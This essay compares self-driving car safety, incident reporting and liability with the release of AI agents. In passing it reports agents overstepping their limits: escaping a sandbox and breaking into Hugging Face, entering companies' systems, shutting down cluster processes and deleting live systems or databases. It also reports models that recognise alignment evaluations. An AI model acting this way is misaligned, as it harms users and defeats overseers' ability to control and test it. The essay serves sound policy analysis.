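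On August 7 the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for tests of advanced models. Carmakers have had to report crashes involving driving automation since 2021, but the letter implies that AI developers had no equivalent federal duty. Google had known about its three cases since July but did not consider them serious enough to disclose. It confirmed them after The Wall Street Journal contacted the company, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted.

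## How far the comparison between cars and AI agents holds

The case for requiring AI developers to report incidents, as carmakers report crashes, depends partly on how much an agent's failure resembles a crash. Several people who know one or both fields have made this comparison and reached opposite conclusions.

### Who draws the comparison, and why

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, uses cars to explain why a good demonstration means little. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that progress is "a march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. His team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years. Nines matter even more for an agent, because it takes many steps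 to finish a task and may fail at any of them.

| Success rate per step | 50-step tasks finished without an error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

The table is too harsh on agents because it assumes that they never notice their own mistakes. Agents also improved a lot in the year after the interview, so they may not need the decade Karpathy expected. But an agent with many nines of reliability can still do great damage in the rare case when it fails, as when Claude tried to shut down processes across much of a computing cluster.

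*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor compare driving software with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far companies could scale up each round. They expect similar limits wherever mistakes have serious consequences. More than 10 million people set up Muse accounts in six weeks, which looks like evidence against their view. They would probably reply that opening an account is not the same as relying on an agent. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

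Narayanan and Kapoor also think the car market rewarded safety, since Waymo leads while Cruise closed and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies can at most suggest a pattern, and one of them, Tesla, which they describe as aggressive, yet had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised system by late 2026. They acknowledge that customers find it hard to judge a product's safety, which is probably harder to do for an agent than for a robotaxi that people can see blocking the street.

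Missy Cummings, who has advised NHTSA on safety, drew five warnings for all AI from car crashes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She warned that automation moves human error from the driver to the people who write the software, that its failures are hard to predict, and that it copes badly with uncertainty. It also needs constant maintenance and can disrupt everything around it, as when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and trapped a driver in a traffic jam. Cummings thought the main difference was that a car could kill, while a language model could only produce nonsense. Agents have narrowed that difference because they run code and spend money.

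*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorts self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four types.

| Type of crash | Share | Did developers expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car possibly braked for something that was not there | 50% | No |
| Someone else did something unexpected | 33% | No |
| The car missed an object | 10% | Yes |
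| The car saw correctly but planned badly | 7% | Yes |

By this count, developers discovered the causes of about five crashes in six only after the cars were on public roads. The largest category, false detections, is doubtful because Cummings infers it from cars being hit from behind. If a fleet causes few other crashes, rear-end crashes will make up a high share of its total even if its cars brake normally, and Waymo reports that its cars have fewer rear-end injuries per mile than human drivers do. The overall finding still supports the argument for releasing agents while they are weak, since real conditions exposed failures that simulation had missed. But testing in real conditions does not have to involve ordinary customers. Cummings recommends physical test ranges, and in 2023 she called for permits and operating boundaries.

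Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, worries about the harm caution can do. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), he contrasts the news coverage of Waymo cars that stalled without crashing during San Francisco's power cut with the lack of coverage of the roughly 115 Americans who die on the roads on an average day. Nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealized driver. His argument depends on Waymo's record of far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents, and delaying a shopping agent rarely leads to a death.

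The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* extends the case for driverless cars to AI policy, arguing that "real-world results, not speculative fears" should decide the rules. But the public has results for cars largely because regulators required companies to report crashes, and an AI policy based on results would also need someone to collect them.

### Matching the parts

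| Cars | AI agents | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Sandbox and permissions | Limit what the system can reach |
| Driver | User who approves actions | Catch mistakes before they do harm |
| Crash report | Incident report | Let others learn of a failure |
| Recall | Model update | Correct a fault in systems already in use |

A sandbox is a computing environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside. A car cannot weaken its geofence, however well it drives, but a sandbox is software, and an agent skilled with software may find a way out. OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox in 2026 before they broke into Hugging Face. People can also leave a sandbox open by mistake, as they did in the tests that let Claude into real companies' systems.

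Permissions limit an AI agent less tightly than a geofence limits a car. A geofence controls where a car drives, and the worst the car can do there is usually a collision. An agent with permission to send email could use it to answer a customer or to leak the whole customer list. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the computer security rule of least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. Someone has to work out what that access is for every task, and many users of Claude Code wrote standing rules that allowed almost anything.

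A user who approves an agent's actions has more time to decide than a driver, because the agent waits for an answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes three ways to oversee an agent: checking its work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it. A driver can monitor and steer, but checking afterwards cannot prevent a crash.

A driver can see the road, but a user of an AI agent often sees one request at a time without knowing where the series is heading. Tech Policy Press's *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* gives the example of an Amazon coding tool that engineers had authorised to help with coding. To fix a problem, it deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a thirteen-hour outage. The article also points out that a record of 47 approvals may show nothing about where they lead.

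Philip Koopman, the car-safety researcher, has examined when a person who answers a machine's questions is still responsible for what it does. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* (2026), he imagines a shuttle that follows a fixed path, so that its driver only has to stop at red lights and go at green ones. He then changes the driver's job one step at a time:

1. The driver moves to a remote office and watches a video feed.
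2. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
3. The software handles most lights, and the driver steps in when it makes a mistake.
4. The software becomes reliable enough that the driver sees a vehicle only when it asks whether a light is red or green.
5. The company renames the driver an "assistant" and says that the software does all the driving.

Koopman sees no reason to stop holding a person responsible for wrongly pressing "go", because nothing technical changes at the last step. The new title helps the company because victims can no longer sue over a driver's negligence and must instead prove the product was defective, which is harder and more expensive.

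An agent's user is in a similar position to the shuttle operator in Koopman's thought experiment, since clicking "approve" makes something happen. But the operator can see the light, and any reasonable person would know it was red. Lemkin could not see that Replit's agent was working on the same database as his live app. The thought experiment therefore supports holding users responsible only for what the developer lets them see. Companies in both industries describe the person's role in a way that suits them. Robotaxi companies say the person answering the question is not the driver, while agent developers tend to say the user is in charge.

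interface, a European policy institute, looks to the driver's immunity under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act for a way to assign liability for agents. Adapting this would require a clear line between the agent acting alone and the user being in control. An agent in auto mode may cross that line many times in an hour.

Car crashes are hard to hide because they attract police, insurers and lawyers, whereas the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that Claude was in their systems. Developers of agents do have better records to search. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify crashes in poor visibility, but Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar incidents and found no others as serious as the four it already knew about. But the developer owns those records and decides whether to search them. Even in the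 car industry, where reporting is compulsory, Cummings complains that companies do not share what they learn from crashes, although airlines did so when they automated in the 1990s.

A recall also creates a public record. The manufacturer has to describe the defect, count the affected cars and report how many it has repaired, and the regulator can ask whether the repair worked. An AI developer can replace a model overnight without doing any of this. A repair to a model may also be less precise, because further training can change behaviour unrelated to the fault. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot update the downloaded copies.

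### Why agents may be harder to release safely

Many copies of an agent can fail in the same way at once. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, each for a different customer, and each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deleting its customer's data on a given day. If the copies fail independently, about one customer a day loses data, and ten would lose it on the same day less than once in 20,000 years. Now suppose all the copies share a flaw, and the condition that triggers it arises on one day in 1,000. The average is still one loss a day, but about once every three years all 1,000 customers lose their data together. A support team that can help one customer a day may not be able to help 1,000 at once.

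Cars can also fail together. *Open questions in physical AI safety* notes that a single physical failure is usually local, but that machines sharing the same model can fail "the same way at the same moment". Waymo's remote staff fell behind in the power cut because so many cars requested help at once, and Tesla has put FSD in about three million cars. But the trigger for a shared failure can spread further among agents. Sun glare affects only cars on certain roads at certain hours, while a malicious web page can reach agents anywhere in the world within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an extreme case in which one agent runs on almost every consumer device and destroys data on a huge scale. They think the real problem there would be letting one company become so dominant.

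Few people try to make a driverless car crash. The best-known sabotage is putting a traffic cone on a Waymo, which stops the car, and Karpathy asked what the equivalent would be for agents. Prompt injection is probably the closest, but it can also turn an agent against its own user. Attackers also make a long safety record less useful as evidence. The rule that a car needs about 275 million miles without a death assumes that danger arrives at a steady rate. An agent could read ten million web pages safely and then fail on every page that carries a newly invented attack, because its record covers only the attacks people had already thought of.

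Karpathy also pointed out that driving is one of thousands of things people do, and that software work has "more surface area". Waymo can study a new city's unusual junctions and local driving habits before it sends in driverless cars, but the developer of a general-purpose agent cannot study in advance everything users might ask it to do.

Self-driving cars' crashes are easy to count and compare with those of human drivers. Agents have no agreed equivalent of the mile, though it could be an action, a task, a session or an hour of work. People also delete databases and fall for fraudulent emails, but the police don't record how often this happens the way they record crashes. A developer can create a benchmark for one kind of mistake, as Anthropic did when it compared professional testers with its classifier on the same dangerous commands, but that comparison covered only one product.

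Without a benchmark, outsiders have to judge the company. Bryant Walker Smith, the law scholar who questioned Waymo's Level 4 label, argues in a piece published by Stanford CIS (2026) that a company's trustworthiness is the best available proxy for the safety of its automated cars. The argument applies even more to agents, though trustworthiness is hard to measure. One useful sign is whether a company discloses its failures before a newspaper asks about them, which Google did not do with its Gemini incidents.

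### Why early release may cost less with agents

Many of an agent's errors can be undone. Lemkin restored his database, and programmers routinely return to an earlier version of their code. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing systems so that actions are reversible, which lets people keep control even when they do not approve each step. A developer can also test an agent on a copy of the real system first. Such testing is far less reliable for a robot, because a simulation only approximates the physical world.

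Coding agents' mistakes are much easier to undo than those of personal agents. Nobody can recall a leaked document, and a payment to a fraudster may be gone within minutes. OpenAI's Dots work where mistakes are harder to undo, and their buyers are less likely than programmers to keep backups. Even a reversible error has to be noticed in time. The argument for releasing agents while they are still weak is therefore stronger for an agent that edits files in a separate copy of a project than for one with access to someone's inbox and bank card.

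Patel suggested to Karpathy that self-driving took so long because its failures did so much harm, and that software might move faster. He said human drivers make a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years of driving. Karpathy replied that a coding mistake can also be catastrophic. Agents work faster than people, so their mistakes can come sooner. If an agent wrote code 50 times as fast as a person and made one disastrous mistake per seven years' worth of human work, that mistake would come about every seven weeks. But the speed helps the developer, who can collect examples and release a correction far sooner than a carmaker, which has to wait for its customers to drive.

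### Whether lessons from weak agents hold for strong ones

Tesla's newest software does the same job as its first version, so a lesson about red lights is still useful years later. AI agents, by contrast, take on different jobs as they become more capable. Less than two years after Anthropic released its clumsy first version of computer use, models were finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and breaking into companies' computer systems.

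The best argument that lessons from cars apply to AI agents is that many of those lessons do not depend on the agent. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, and that many limits on its power should lie outside the system. They think this would be true even if AI learned to improve itself. Replit's separation of test and live databases protects customers from a clumsy agent and should also protect them from a skilled one, as long as the agent cannot obtain the password to the live database. Backups, activity logs, incident reports and the habit of checking them are useful in the same way.

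The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues from history that early accidents can be useful. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm, a self-copying program meant only to measure the size of the network, and it brought thousands of computers to a halt. The accident led institutions to prepare for the deliberate attacks that followed. The foundation thinks people should "even welcome" incidents like the attack on Hugging Face for the same reason. The lesson could apply to attacks unlike the worm because it was about weaknesses in the network and in people's readiness. The example depends on luck, however, because institutions could recover from the first serious accident.

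The opposing case is that a weak system may behave well only because it is weak. An agent that stays in its sandbox may be obeying the rules or may be unable to get out, and developers learn little about a stronger agent until they know which. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that no amount of investment will change this in the foreseeable future. Koopman agrees that testing cannot establish safety, but he told James (2026), in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, that safety engineering can fill the gap, provided that AI developers learn it. He was speaking, however, about machines such as robotaxis and household robots, whose makers can at least list many of the physical hazards.

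Users may even get into the habit of not checking weak agents, as drivers stopped watching the road, which would leave them badly prepared for more powerful ones. An unwatched car is still limited to what a car can do. AI developers also have less time than self-driving car companies to absorb what they learn. Waymo spent about three years carrying invited riders near Phoenix before it opened driverless rides to everyone there, while Anthropic went from its first computer-use beta to a model with level 3 safeguards in seven months.

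In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, a small direct test of transfer, two newer models did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5. But the newer models recognised that it was a simulation, so part of their improvement may be in recognising tests. A car does not behave differently because it suspects a test unless its maker programs it to, whereas UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.
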